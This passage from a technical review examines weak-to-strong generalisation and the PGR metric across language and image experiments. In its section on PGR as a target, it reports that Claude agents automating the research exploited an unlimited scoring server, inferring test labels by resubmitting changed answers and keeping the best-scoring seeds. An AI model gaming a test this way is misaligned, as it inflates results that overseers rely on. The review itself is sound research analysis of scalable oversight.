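Burns and colleagues estimated how much performance is lost by stopping training at the wrong point. They used ground truth to choose the best point, which they call cheating. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and about 10 higher than when they chose the stopping point with weak labels, the method allowed in their main experiments. With a 20-point accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling, 15 percentage points of PGR correspond to 3 points of accuracy. On reward modelling,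 the improvement was about 5 percentage points. When the gap between the models was large, adding the confidence loss reduced the advantage of choosing the stopping point with ground truth rather than weak labels from 15 percentage points to roughly 5. This supports the view that the confidence loss works by reducing imitation.

Burns and colleagues note that part of the improvement comes from picking the highest of several noisy scores. The highest of ten independent scores, each with a standard error of one point, would be about 1.5 points above their true average. Successive checkpoints give mostly the same answers to the same test questions, so the real inflation is much smaller. Still, reporting the checkpoint that scores best on the test set raises the PGR even if the student has not generalised any better.

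### Labels with manufactured errors

Burns and colleagues controlled the supervisor's errors to separate averaging from the other explanations. They used a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family to extract features from SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a linear probe limited to the first $k$ features and trained on 10,000 examples. The student was a probe with more features, trained on the supervisor's labels for another 13,000 examples. Because the student had all of the supervisor's features, it could in principle reproduce every mistake the supervisor made.

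In these runs, the student's accuracy stayed close to the supervisor's as $k$ varied. The student agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was correct, though less than 100% of the time, probably because of the limited data and light regularisation. A student with better features therefore gained almost nothing when it could easily represent its supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' labels with ground truth labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracies. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. The features don't predict which labels were flipped, so the best rule a student can learn from them is still the correct one.

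The third set of runs combined the two kinds of error. The labels came from the 300-feature probe, and varying fractions of them were then flipped at random. The student recovered to about the probe's accuracy, which means it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The mixed case shows a weakness of PGR. Suppose the 300-feature probe is 80% accurate and the ceiling is 90%. A student that copies the probe has a PGR of 0. Flipping a quarter of the probe's answers at random lowers their accuracy to 65%. If a student trained on the flipped answers still reaches 80%, its PGR is (80 − 65)/(90 − 65), or 0.6. The student is no more accurate than before, and its PGR is higher only because the supervisor was made worse in a way that is easy to undo.

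In further experiments on several language datasets, Burns and colleagues flipped enough labels to match a real weak model's error rate, but varied which ones they flipped. They chose the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the items on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right with most confidence. PGR varied greatly between these schemes, although the labels were equally accurate. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, students learned the errors very quickly. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's labels, students often improved at first and then began to copy, which suggests that ordinary weak labels contain both random errors and errors a student can learn.

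### Errors that a future model could imitate

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's opinion of whether the answer was correct. With naive finetuning, average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed real gains.

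This matters because future models will probably be able to imitate their human supervisors more easily than the student in this experiment can imitate its weak one. GPT-4's pretraining did not specifically train it to predict how a much smaller language model would misjudge a science question, so it has to learn its supervisor's habits from the weak labels alone, and it seems to do so slowly. A future model trained on vast amounts of human writing would probably predict human judgements very well, including the mistaken ones. If people supplied the labels, "what a rater would say" would fit them better than the truth would, and the model would already have a good representation of it. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency and say that it may inflate today's results.

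How much it inflates them is unknown. A real prompt does not contain the rater's verdict, so the near-zero PGR is close to a worst case. It is only weakly reassuring that larger students tended to copy less, because those students did not get better at predicting their supervisors as they grew, whereas larger models do tend to get better at predicting people.

### The training method sets the ceiling

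PGR depends on how the experimenters trained the ceiling model, even if the student copies nothing. If a supervisor scored 60% and its student 70%, the student's PGR would be 0.83 with Burns and colleagues' plain probe as the ceiling (72%), 0.56 with their probe after finetuning on weak labels (78%), and 0.45 with their full finetuning (82%).

The 78% result is also relevant to elicitation. All the probes use the model's final internal features, and finetuning on weak labels made right and wrong answers much easier to separate linearly in those features. The probe on the finetuned features closed 60% of the gap between the plain probe and full finetuning, and it clearly beat the naive student's own answers. The weak labels had therefore improved the student's representation of the task by more than its answers showed. Burns and colleagues compare this to earlier work in which models trained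 on biased labels gave biased answers but still represented the correct concept internally.

On this evidence, some of the gap between student and ceiling comes from knowledge that the student has but does not use. How much is uncertain, because the last probe was trained on correct labels and may have learned new information from them. Image experiments mostly use a linear probe for the ceiling, so their PGRs correspond to the 72% figure, not the 82% one.

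The ceiling may also be too low because it leaves out what the supervisor knows. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* argues that a supervisor is sometimes right where the strong model is wrong, so a student that combined the correct answers of both could exceed the usual ceiling. Across 180 training runs with 12 model pairs and 15 datasets, students gained more when the two models made different mistakes, and the paper infers from this that supervisors pass on complementary knowledge. But the same correlation would appear under pure elicitation, since a strong model with different mistakes is more often right where its supervisor is wrong.

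### Replication with open models

OpenAI's models were not available to outsiders, so EleutherAI replicated the experiment with other models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets. Four datasets had no gap to recover, and PGR was positive on the other 21. The basic effect is therefore not limited to the GPT-4 family.

The attempts to increase it were much less successful. The confidence loss had a small advantage over cross-entropy, but two tests across datasets gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. EleutherAI estimated that its two models fall in a range of sizes where the loss also had little effect in Burns and colleagues' experiments, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

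EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data and used the new labels to train a fresh copy of the strong model. If copying were the main problem, the second student should do better, since its labels contain fewer of the supervisor's errors. Two rounds of relabelling did not consistently improve performance.

The group's probe experiments test the averaging explanation more directly. One probe used the simplest form of averaging, predicting each answer from the weak labels of the 50 training examples nearest to it in Llama's middle-layer features. If averaging explained most of the gain, this probe should have roughly matched the finetuned student. It did worse on many datasets, in some cases with an extremely low PGR, and so did a logistic probe on the same features. Part of the shortfall may come from using frozen features, which also lowered the results of Burns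 and colleagues' probes by ten points, so this is moderate evidence against averaging as the whole explanation.

Filtering the labels gave mixed results. EleutherAI dropped the roughly 10% of the data where a probe disagreed most with the supervisor, and the students generally did worse than with naive training. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels their supervisors were most confident about, which helped when about 60% of the labels were correct but not when 70% to 80% were. In *Trust Functions* (2026), the filter is a network that predicts from the supervisor's internal states whether each weak label is correct. The student trains only on the labels with high predicted trust, and the paper describes the resulting generalisation as nearly lossless. Such a filter can remove systematic errors that averaging leaves in place, but a high PGR then partly reflects how well the filter detects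 errors rather than how the student responds to them.

### How PGR varies between language tasks

The variation is easy to see in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, because the supervisor's scores and the ceilings were similar across its three tasks. GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B on SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about everyday stories). The supervisor scored between 65% and 67% on each task, and the ceilings were between 90% and 93%.

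| PGR by training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Selective use of weak labels | 65% | 15% | 35% |

The size of the gap cannot explain these differences. The same student, with supervisors of almost the same accuracy, recovered nearly half of the gap on one task and almost none on another. With the confidence loss, the BoolQ student did worse than its supervisor, presumably because the student's early predictions were not good enough to reinforce.

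The selective method in the last row replaces a weak label with the student's own answer whenever a classifier predicts that the student can answer correctly. The classifier is trained on other datasets with ground truth labels. The method's higher PGR therefore depends partly on the student's existing knowledge and partly on those labels, neither of which comes from the weak supervisor.

### Prompting and label-free methods

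PGR doesn't account for how well the strong model does before it is trained on the weak labels. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 85%, and the strong model scores 75% when prompted with the question. Its PGR is already 0.6. To measure what the weak labels contributed, experimenters have to compare the student with a model that never saw them.

Burns and colleagues tested prompting on seven language tasks. It worked poorly for most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models came close to full finetuning on many tasks. With five weakly labelled examples they did worse, but still matched or beat students naively finetuned on weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both. For the largest models, then, much of the knowledge behind a high PGR is easy to elicit. Burns and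 colleagues suspect that pretraining leakage especially helps prompting, because a model responds well to questions that resemble its training text.

Later work dispensed with the supervisor altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training data through a method called internal coherence maximisation. It searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

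$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

$P(D)$ measures how confidently the model predicts each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps others to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

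On truthfulness questions and on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, models finetuned on these labels matched models finetuned on ground truth, which means they reached the benchmark's ceiling with no supervisor. On truthfulness, this held for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the 8-billion-parameter one fell moderately short.

Wen and colleagues also used people as the weak supervisors, which few weak-to-strong experiments do. Labels from individual crowdworkers produced a less accurate model than the label-free method did at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Another task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators labelled 48 examples for use in prompts and were right 53.8% of the time, close to chance. On 100 test pairs they scored 60%, with a standard error of about five points. The model reached about 80% with either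 the label-free method or ground truth labels, while prompting with the human labels gave lower accuracy. With people as the weak supervisors, the label-free method would have a PGR of about 1, even though it used none of their labels.

The method fails when the model has no reason to think of the right concept. In one task, the researchers always counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to pick the better poem. Label-free training did no better than guessing. A weak supervisor who had noticed the preference, however unreliably, would have supplied the missing information. Tasks like this are therefore a stronger test of weak supervision than tasks where the model can guess what the experimenters want.

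*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes accuracy without labels to a search for coherent answers, which amounts to preferring the answers that are simplest to describe given what the model learned in pretraining. The search uses no labels, but pretraining used a huge body of human text, so the whole procedure is only partly unsupervised. On this account, high scores without a supervisor are closely related to pretraining leakage, and a PGR near 1 on a familiar language task may mostly measure how well pretraining covered that task.

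### PGR as a target

Selection against ground truth is a much larger concern when a search optimises PGR directly, as Anthropic's agents did in 2026, than when a few researchers compare a few methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training Qwen3-4B-Base with labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, for a combined 800 hours and at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, the data on which developers tune a method.

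Some agents exploited the server. If a test set has $n$ items and the gap in accuracy is $G$, correcting one prediction raises PGR by $1/(nG)$. With 1,000 items and a gap of 0.2, that is 0.005. An agent can change one answer, resubmit, and infer the correct label from the change in score. Agents did this for the five items they were least sure about. Others trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions stopped these tactics only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

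The legitimate methods are informative about elicitation. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, first searched the strong model's internal features, without using labels, for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. The weak labels then determined which end of the direction meant "better". They also served as targets in a short round of training that favoured examples on which the direction and the weak labels agreed. The final stage again used no labels and rewarded the student for being confident and for giving the same verdict when the two replies were swapped. The supervisor mostly served to identify the task, which is what elicitation requires.

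The gains only partly carried over to new tasks. The best method still had a much higher PGR than the methods people had tuned, on both mathematics and coding. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much poorer there. The researchers used the same two models throughout and kept the methods fixed, but retuned the methods' settings for each task. Testing on harder questions from the same domain was not a sufficient safeguard, because some tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked on those questions.

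The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which gained only 0.5 points, changed both the model and the data. Anthropic's summary describes the method used there as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account, that method had reached 0.78 on the chat data, while another had reached 0.97. The method corrects weak labels using the untrained model's own preferences, which were too weak on Anthropic's production data to correct much. The researchers had asked the model only for a one-token choice between two replies, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have produced a stronger signal.

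## The first test on images: AlexNet supervising DINO

Pretraining leakage is hard to avoid with language models because most of their training text was written by people. That text includes exam questions with answers, film reviews with star ratings and arguments about right and wrong. A model trained on it has therefore already learned to predict the kinds of answers a competent person would give. Weak labels may then only have to indicate which familiar task the experimenters want the model to do.

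A superhuman model would lack this help on the tasks that matter most, those beyond human ability, because no text written by people contains the answers. It could only have picked up the relevant knowledge indirectly, for instance from patterns in unlabelled data. Burns and colleagues suspect that such latent knowledge is harder to elicit, in which case results on language tasks are too optimistic. Adding more language tasks would not let us measure by how much, because leakage affects nearly all of them.

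Some vision models, however, learn from images without captions or category names. Burns and colleagues used two of them as strong students in a small experiment.

### How DINO learns from unlabelled images

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced DINO, the method behind both models, in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. DINO is a form of self-supervised pretraining, which trains a model on unlabelled data with a target computed from the data itself.

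DINO uses two copies of a network. The first copy receives several random crops of a picture, some covering most of it and others only a small part. The second copy receives only the large crops. Training adjusts the first copy so that its output for one crop matches the second copy's output for a different crop. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first copy's weights, so the second copy improves as the first does.

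The network has to represent what a dog's ear and the whole dog have in common to produce matching outputs for the two crops. Each output is a long list of numbers that nobody has assigned to categories, and training uses no labels such as "dog". Two other adjustments stop the network from giving the same output for every picture, which would satisfy the matching rule without any learning. After pretraining, researchers remove the output layers and keep the features underneath, which describe each picture with 2,048 numbers in one of the two models and 768 in the other.

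### The experiment and its scores

The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Burns and colleagues used a copy already trained on ImageNet's training set, which has about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They then used AlexNet to label ImageNet's validation set, a separate set of 50,000 photographs.

The two strong models were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/8, a transformer that divides a picture into patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Burns and colleagues froze both, trained linear probes on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 of the photographs, and tested the probes on the other 10,000. For the ceiling, they trained probes on ground-truth labels instead.

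| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (AlexNet) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Strong student | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Strong ceiling | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Student's gain over AlexNet | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Published PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

Apart from rounding, the published PGRs follow from the accuracies: 4.1/7.1 for ResNet-50 and 7.6/18.3 for ViT-B/8. ViT-B/8 gained nearly twice as much accuracy and ended up as the better classifier, so anyone who chose between the two models by PGR would pick the worse one. ViT-B/8 has the lower PGR because its ceiling is 11.2 points higher.

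The ResNet-50 figure is also much less certain. With 10,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about half a point. If the errors were independent, the standard error of PGR would be about 3 percentage points for ViT-B/8 and 8 or 9 for ResNet-50, because ResNet-50's gap is only 7.1 points.

Burns and colleagues concluded that weak-to-strong generalisation extends beyond language and also works when the strong model's knowledge of the task is latent. Both students beat AlexNet by several standard errors, but the share of the strong models' ability they recovered depends on the ceiling.

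### A ceiling built on forty labels per class

The ceiling probes learned from 40,000 correct labels, about 40 per category, while AlexNet had learned from roughly 32 times as many. On the language tasks, the supervisor and the ceiling model each received half of the dataset, so neither had this advantage.

Caron and colleagues had already trained linear probes on the same two DINO models with the full ImageNet training set. Those probes scored 75.3% with ResNet-50 and 80.1% with ViT-B/8. With these scores as ceilings, PGR becomes

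$$\text{ResNet-50: } \frac{60.7-56.6}{75.3-56.6} = 22\% \qquad \text{ViT-B/8: } \frac{64.2-56.6}{80.1-56.6} = 32\%$$

The students are the same as before, but ResNet-50's PGR has fallen by more than half and is now lower than ViT-B/8's. ResNet-50's ceiling rises by 11.6 points with the additional labels, and ViT-B/8's by only 5.2. One likely reason is that a probe on ResNet-50 needs more examples, because it has about two million weights, compared with fewer than 800,000 for a probe on ViT-B/8.

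Caron and colleagues also varied the number of labels. A probe on DINO's ResNet-50 features scored 55.1% with 1% of ImageNet's labels, 67.8% with 10% and 72.1% with all of them. The last figure is lower than 75.3% partly because these probes trained without random crops and flips. The 40,000 labels in the weak-to-strong experiment are about 3% of the training set, and the ceiling of 63.7% falls between the first two scores, as expected. With only 1% of the labels, or about 13 pictures per category, the ceiling would have been below AlexNet's own score and PGR would have been invalid.

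The features stayed frozen throughout, so the additional labels only helped the probe find the categories in the representation and could not have improved the representation itself. The information needed for 75.3% accuracy was already there when the ceiling probe scored 63.7%, so that ceiling is a poor estimate of "everything the strong model knows". Even the full-data probe is not an upper limit, because finetuning the whole network does better, as it does with language models. Finetuning raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a version of the transformer with larger patches, from 78.2% to 82.8%.

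However, a good argument for the lower ceiling is that it uses the same pictures as the student, so the gap between them comes from the quality of the labels. The full-data ceiling has better labels and more pictures, and a student with a million weak labels would probably also have scored higher than one with 40,000. The recalculated PGRs of 22% and 32% therefore understate how well weak supervision could do with as many pictures as the full-data ceiling had. Testing this properly would require a million new photographs, because AlexNet is probably more accurate on the pictures it trained on than on new ones.

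The student closes 57.8% of the gap when the ceiling is a probe trained on 40 correct labels per category, and 22% when the probe is trained on more than a thousand. Both figures are valid, but neither measures the share of the model's knowledge that AlexNet elicited.

The full-data probes also show how the students compare with the alternative of training the strong model directly on the labels used to train AlexNet. These probes misclassify 24.7% of pictures with ResNet-50 and 19.9% with ViT-B/8, while the students misclassify 39.3% and 35.8%. The outperforming ratio is therefore about 0.63 for ResNet-50 and 0.56 for ViT-B/8, so direct training does clearly better in both cases. AlexNet is a weak supervisor because of its design, not because it lacked correct labels.

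### Repeating the experiment

The code released by Burns and colleagues includes this experiment and scores from a new run of both pairs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) also repeated the experiment. The table shows all three sets of results and the full-data ceilings used for the last column. The 62.0% for the 2025 run with ResNet-50 was calculated from the published PGR.

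| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR with full-data ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original paper | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, released code | 56.6% | 61.9% | 64.5% | 67% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, 2025 run | 56.3% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 74% | 30% |
| ViT-B/8, original paper | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% | 32% |
| ViT-B/8, released code | 56.6% | 66.6% | 74.0% | 57% | 43% |
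| ViT-B/8, 2025 run | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 61% | 47% |

The student beats AlexNet in every run, so the basic effect holds up well. In all three comparisons, ResNet-50 has the smaller gain in accuracy but the higher PGR, because measuring the gain against the full-data ceilings reverses the order of the two models.

PGR is much less stable. The ceilings differ by less than a point between runs, but ViT-B/8's student is 2.4 points better with the released code than in the paper, and its PGR is 16 percentage points higher. The sampling of test images is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Jeon and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 experiment on five random splits of the validation set and found a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points in PGR. The original figure is nearly three standard deviations below their average.

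Differences in training are a more plausible explanation. The paper reports a learning rate, a batch size of 128, and 20 passes through the data for ResNet-50 and 5 for ViT-B/8. The released code uses the same learning rate and number of passes, but it trains the probes in batches of 100 and lowers the learning rate to zero along a cosine curve, which the paper's description of the experiment does not mention. Jeon and colleagues also used the cosine schedule, and they chose among several learning rates and between 30 and 100 passes by validation loss. Longer training is probably not the main cause, since the released code reached nearly the same student accuracy with 5 passes. A falling learning rate could affect the student more than the ceiling, because the final training steps then fit individual wrong labels less closely. This is a guess, because no published run isolates the effect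 of the schedule.

Jeon and colleagues also used a slightly weaker supervisor for ViT-B/8. They wanted several versions of AlexNet, so they gave the ready-made network a new, randomly initialised output layer each time and trained it for 20 passes on ImageNet. These versions averaged 54.9%, 1.7 points below the original. The student's score hardly differed from the one in the released run, but the lower supervisor score raised PGR. With a supervisor at 56.6%, the same student and ceiling would have a PGR of 57%, almost exactly the figure from the released code.

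The code also shows that the student trains on AlexNet's probabilities for all 1,000 categories, so the weak labels contain more information than AlexNet's accuracy measures. A photograph of a husky might come with 40% for "malamute", 35% for "husky" and almost nothing for "teapot". The top answer is wrong, but the label still puts most of the probability on two similar breeds. On a yes-or-no language task, a probability can only express how confident the supervisor is. Burns and colleagues published no image run with AlexNet's top answers alone, so the contribution of the other probabilities is unknown. Their script also calculates how often student and supervisor agree, but the published results leave this out, so it is also unknown how many of AlexNet's errors the students copied.

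### Other training methods on the same pair

Jeon and colleagues compared several methods on AlexNet and ViT-B/8, mostly averaging over ten runs. One method was their own, RAVEN, which they designed for supervisors trained on different data from the student's. During training, RAVEN learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, starting with the images on which all of them agree.

| Method | Supervisors | Student's accuracy | PGR |
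|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 1 | 66.8% | 61% |
| Confidence loss | 1 | 68.3% | 68% |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 1 | 67.9% | 66% |
| Bootstrapping | 1 | 65.7% | 55% |
| Average of several supervisors | 3 | 67.1% | 62% |
| Bayesian combination | 3 | 50.0% | −24% |
| RAVEN | 3 | 67.9% | 66% |
| RAVEN | 7 | 68.4% | 69% |
| Co-supervised learning | 7 | 68.6% | 70% |

The confidence loss, which greatly helped the largest language models, adds only 7 percentage points here, or 1.4 points of accuracy. It is still one of the better methods, and it needs only one supervisor. Co-supervised learning, the best method in the table, beats it by 0.3 points but takes its labels from a group of specialised supervisors.

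Averaging three supervisors barely helps. Random errors would partly cancel, so this suggests that the supervisors share most of their errors. They probably do because each one started from the same trained AlexNet with a new output layer.

In bootstrapping, AlexNet supervises a model of intermediate strength, DINO's ResNet-50, which then labels the pictures for ViT-B/8. ResNet-50 should be a more accurate supervisor than AlexNet, yet ViT-B/8 does worse than with naive training. One possible reason is that the two DINO models were pretrained with the same method on the same pictures, so ResNet-50's mistakes may be easier for ViT-B/8 to learn than AlexNet's. Another is that ResNet-50 labels the same pictures it has just trained on, where it may repeat many of AlexNet's errors.

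All the methods except bootstrapping and the Bayesian combination fall within 1.8 points of one another, which is less than the 2.4-point gap between Burns and colleagues' two naive runs on this pair. In the 2025 comparison, no student's standard deviation exceeds 0.24 points, which suggests that the ranking is fairly reliable for one training recipe and one split of the data. But a new method that beats the original 41.5% on this pair may do so entirely because of its training recipe, so it has to be compared with a naive student trained the same way.

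Jeon and colleagues also tried a newer encoder, a large transformer from DINOv2, the successor to DINO. It did not reliably recover a larger share of the gap than a small DINO transformer. With ResNet-18 as the supervisor and naive training, the DINOv2 student had an average PGR of 27% and the DINO student 20%. With SqueezeNet, a very compact network, both averaged 14%. The two students differ in size as well as pretraining. The averages cover several image datasets, so they aren't comparable with the AlexNet results on ImageNet.

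### Whether the experiment is free of leakage

Burns and colleagues wrote that their image experiment does not have the leakage problem, because the DINO models "did not observe direct supervision" for any classification task. DINO did train without labels, but Caron and colleagues pretrained it on ImageNet's photographs, which people had selected by category. ImageNet's creators began with a list of categories and had people check that each candidate picture matched its category. As a result, the 1,000 test categories are all well represented and most pictures have one clear subject. Two crops of such a picture usually show parts of the same object, so a network that learns to match them also learns much of what it needs to tell the categories apart.

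Caron and colleagues' own results show that the choice of pretraining pictures affects the features DINO learns. They used DINO to pretrain one small transformer on ImageNet and another of the same design on 1.2 million photographs of landmarks, a collection of about the same size. They tested how well the features could find other photographs of a given building, measured by mean average precision, which is higher when the correct pictures come earlier in the ranking. On the hard version of a test with Paris landmarks, the encoder pretrained on ImageNet scored 34.4 and the one pretrained on landmarks scored 51.6. On the equivalent Oxford test, the scores were 13.7 and 24.3. Neither encoder was trained with labels, so the much better features came from pictures that suited the task.

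Which encoder is stronger can also depend on the images. With probes trained on 1% of the labels, DINO's small transformer beat its ResNet-50 by 9.4 points on ImageNet but trailed it by 0.2 points on Places205, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. Both encoders were pretrained on ImageNet, so at least some of the transformer's advantage is specific to that kind of image.

People's knowledge of the task also influenced the method. Caron and colleagues compared variants of DINO by their accuracy on ImageNet's labelled validation set, the same 50,000 pictures that Burns and colleagues later split between training and testing. A transformer pretrained without the small crops scored 72.5% instead of 76.1%, and one with a squared-error loss scored 62.4%, so the final design kept the small crops and the cross-entropy loss. With so many pictures, a few dozen comparisons would hardly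 inflate the test scores, but they do favour a method whose features suit ImageNet's categories. DINO also changes the colours of its crops at random, which makes the network rely less on colour. This is sensible for naming objects but would be a poor choice for judging whether fruit is ripe.

However, DINO's pretraining used no labels, so it had no indication that two photographs of different huskies belong to the same category. A language model, by contrast, may have been trained on the test question and its answer. DINO's features also contain information that ImageNet's labels do not supply. Caron and colleagues turned the small DINO transformer's attention maps into outlines of objects, and these had a 45.9% overlap with the true outlines, compared with 27.3% for the same architecture trained on labels. An encoder that had only absorbed the categories through the selection of pictures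 would probably not do better than one trained on the labels.

The reply is convincing about leaked answers, and here the image experiment improves on the language tasks. It is less convincing about the wider purpose of imitating a model whose knowledge goes beyond what people can judge. People have to recognise the categories to collect a thousand good pictures of each. If nobody could evaluate a task, people could not assemble such a balanced collection for it or compare pretraining methods by their accuracy on the task. Curation is therefore a form of indirect supervision, much weaker than labels, that might not be available in the real problem.

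How much selection by category contributes to the student's gain is an open question. An experimenter could pretrain DINO on landmarks or on unsorted images, then repeat the AlexNet experiment. Caron and colleagues named random uncurated images as a next step for DINO in 2021, for reasons unrelated to weak supervision. If the student still beat AlexNet by a wide margin, selection by category could not be the main cause. The comparison would have to include accuracies as well as PGR, because poorer features would lower both the student's accuracy and the ceiling, and PGR could stay the same or even rise.

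## Image studies with distilled networks and image–text models

DINO learned without labels, but the choice of its training photographs indirectly gave it information about ImageNet's categories. Other image studies have used students with no pretraining, or students pretrained on captions, which reveal more about the categories because they often name the object in the picture. If PGR measured how well weak labels elicit existing knowledge, students without pretraining should score close to zero.

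### The adaptive confidence loss

*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first study devoted to weak-to-strong generalisation in vision, and appeared two months after Burns and colleagues' paper. It adapted distillation, in which a small network usually learns from a large one, by having the small network teach the large one.

They also modified the confidence loss, which rewards the student for standing by its own predictions. Instead of a threshold, Guo and colleagues used the student's top category as its own prediction, which works for any number of categories. They replaced the hand-set weight $\alpha$ with a weight $\beta$ that differs from picture to picture:

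$$L_{\text{AC}} = (1-\beta(x))\cdot\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \beta(x)\cdot\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

$$\beta(x) = \frac{\exp\big(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big)}{\exp\big(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))\big) + \exp\big(\text{CE}(f(x), \hat f_w(x))\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ and $f_w(x)$ are the category probabilities that the student and the supervisor assign to picture $x$, and $\hat f(x)$ and $\hat f_w(x)$ are their most probable categories. The stated aim is for the student to rely more on its own prediction when it is confident.

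The printed formula does the reverse. Cross-entropy against a single category is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives it. The exponentials undo the logarithms, which leaves

$$\beta = \frac{p_w}{p_s + p_w}$$

where $p_s$ is the student's probability for its own top category and $p_w$ its probability for the supervisor's. If the two models agree, $\beta$ is 0.5. Suppose instead that the student gives 80% to "husky" and 10% to "malamute", and the supervisor chose "malamute". Then $\beta$ is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, so the supervisor's label gets 89% of the weight although the student confidently disagrees. A minus sign before each cross-entropy in the exponents would make $\beta$ 0.89, as intended. The paper's analysis of $\beta$ doesn't reveal which version the team ran, because it concentrates on the pictures where $\beta$ is 0.5, and agreement gives that value with either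 sign.

The two losses perform similarly. When students learned CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories) from weak labels alone, the adaptive loss beat the original by 0.2 to 0.4 points for all five pairs of networks. In Jeon and colleagues' comparison with AlexNet and DINO, the adaptive loss did slightly worse.

### Training with and without ground truth

According to the abstract of *Vision Superalignment*, the method "surpasses the outcomes of fine-tuning strong models with whole datasets", but this is true only of students that also had the ground truth.

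In most of the experiments, the student trains on both the supervisor's predictions and the correct labels. On CIFAR-100, the network ResNet32×4 reaches 79.90% with ground truth alone and 80.99% when ShuffleNet-V1, which scores 72.40%, also supervises it. These scores give a PGR of 115% under the usual formula. But the student has the same correct labels as the ceiling model, plus the supervisor's predictions, so the result is relevant to distillation but isn't evidence about supervision without correct labels.

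A smaller set of runs used only the supervisor's predictions, as a weak-to-strong experiment requires. Every student beat its supervisor but stayed below its ceiling. Guo and colleagues don't report PGR, but it can be calculated from their accuracies. In the table, the student's accuracy is for plain distillation, and the supervisor's accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, is derived from the published gain.

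| Supervisor and student | Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR with adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet32×4 | CIFAR-100 | 72.40% | 77.92% | 79.90% | 74% | 81% |
| ShuffleNet-V1, WRN-40-2 | CIFAR-100 | 72.40% | 76.45% | 77.20% | 84% | 89% |
| MobileNet-V2, VGG13 | CIFAR-100 | 66.85% | 72.13% | 75.26% | 63% | 72% |
| MobileNet-V2, ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 66.85% | 73.32% | 80.43% | 48% | 58% |
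| ShuffleNet-V2, ResNet32×4 | CIFAR-100 | 74.44% | 78.27% | 79.90% | 70% | 84% |
| ResNet50, ViT-B | ImageNet | 80.36% | 82.32% | 83.53% | 62% | 68% |
| ResNet50, ViT-B | iNaturalist | 67.42% | 71.57% | 75.28% | 53% | 58% |

As with the two DINO models, PGR can rank students in the wrong order. Of MobileNet-V2's two students, ResNet50 gained more and reached higher accuracy, but its PGR is 15 percentage points lower because its ceiling is higher. PGR also depends on the distillation method. When ResNet32×4 learned to match ShuffleNet-V1's internal features instead of its predictions, its accuracy was 75.74% and its PGR was 45%, compared with a PGR of 74% for plain distillation.

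The larger network was not always the stronger one. In one experiment on few-shot learning, where a network has only a few examples of each category, ResNet18 served as the weak supervisor and scored 66.51%. This was already above the ceiling of 65.08%, which the larger ResNet36 scored without a supervisor.

### A high PGR without pretraining

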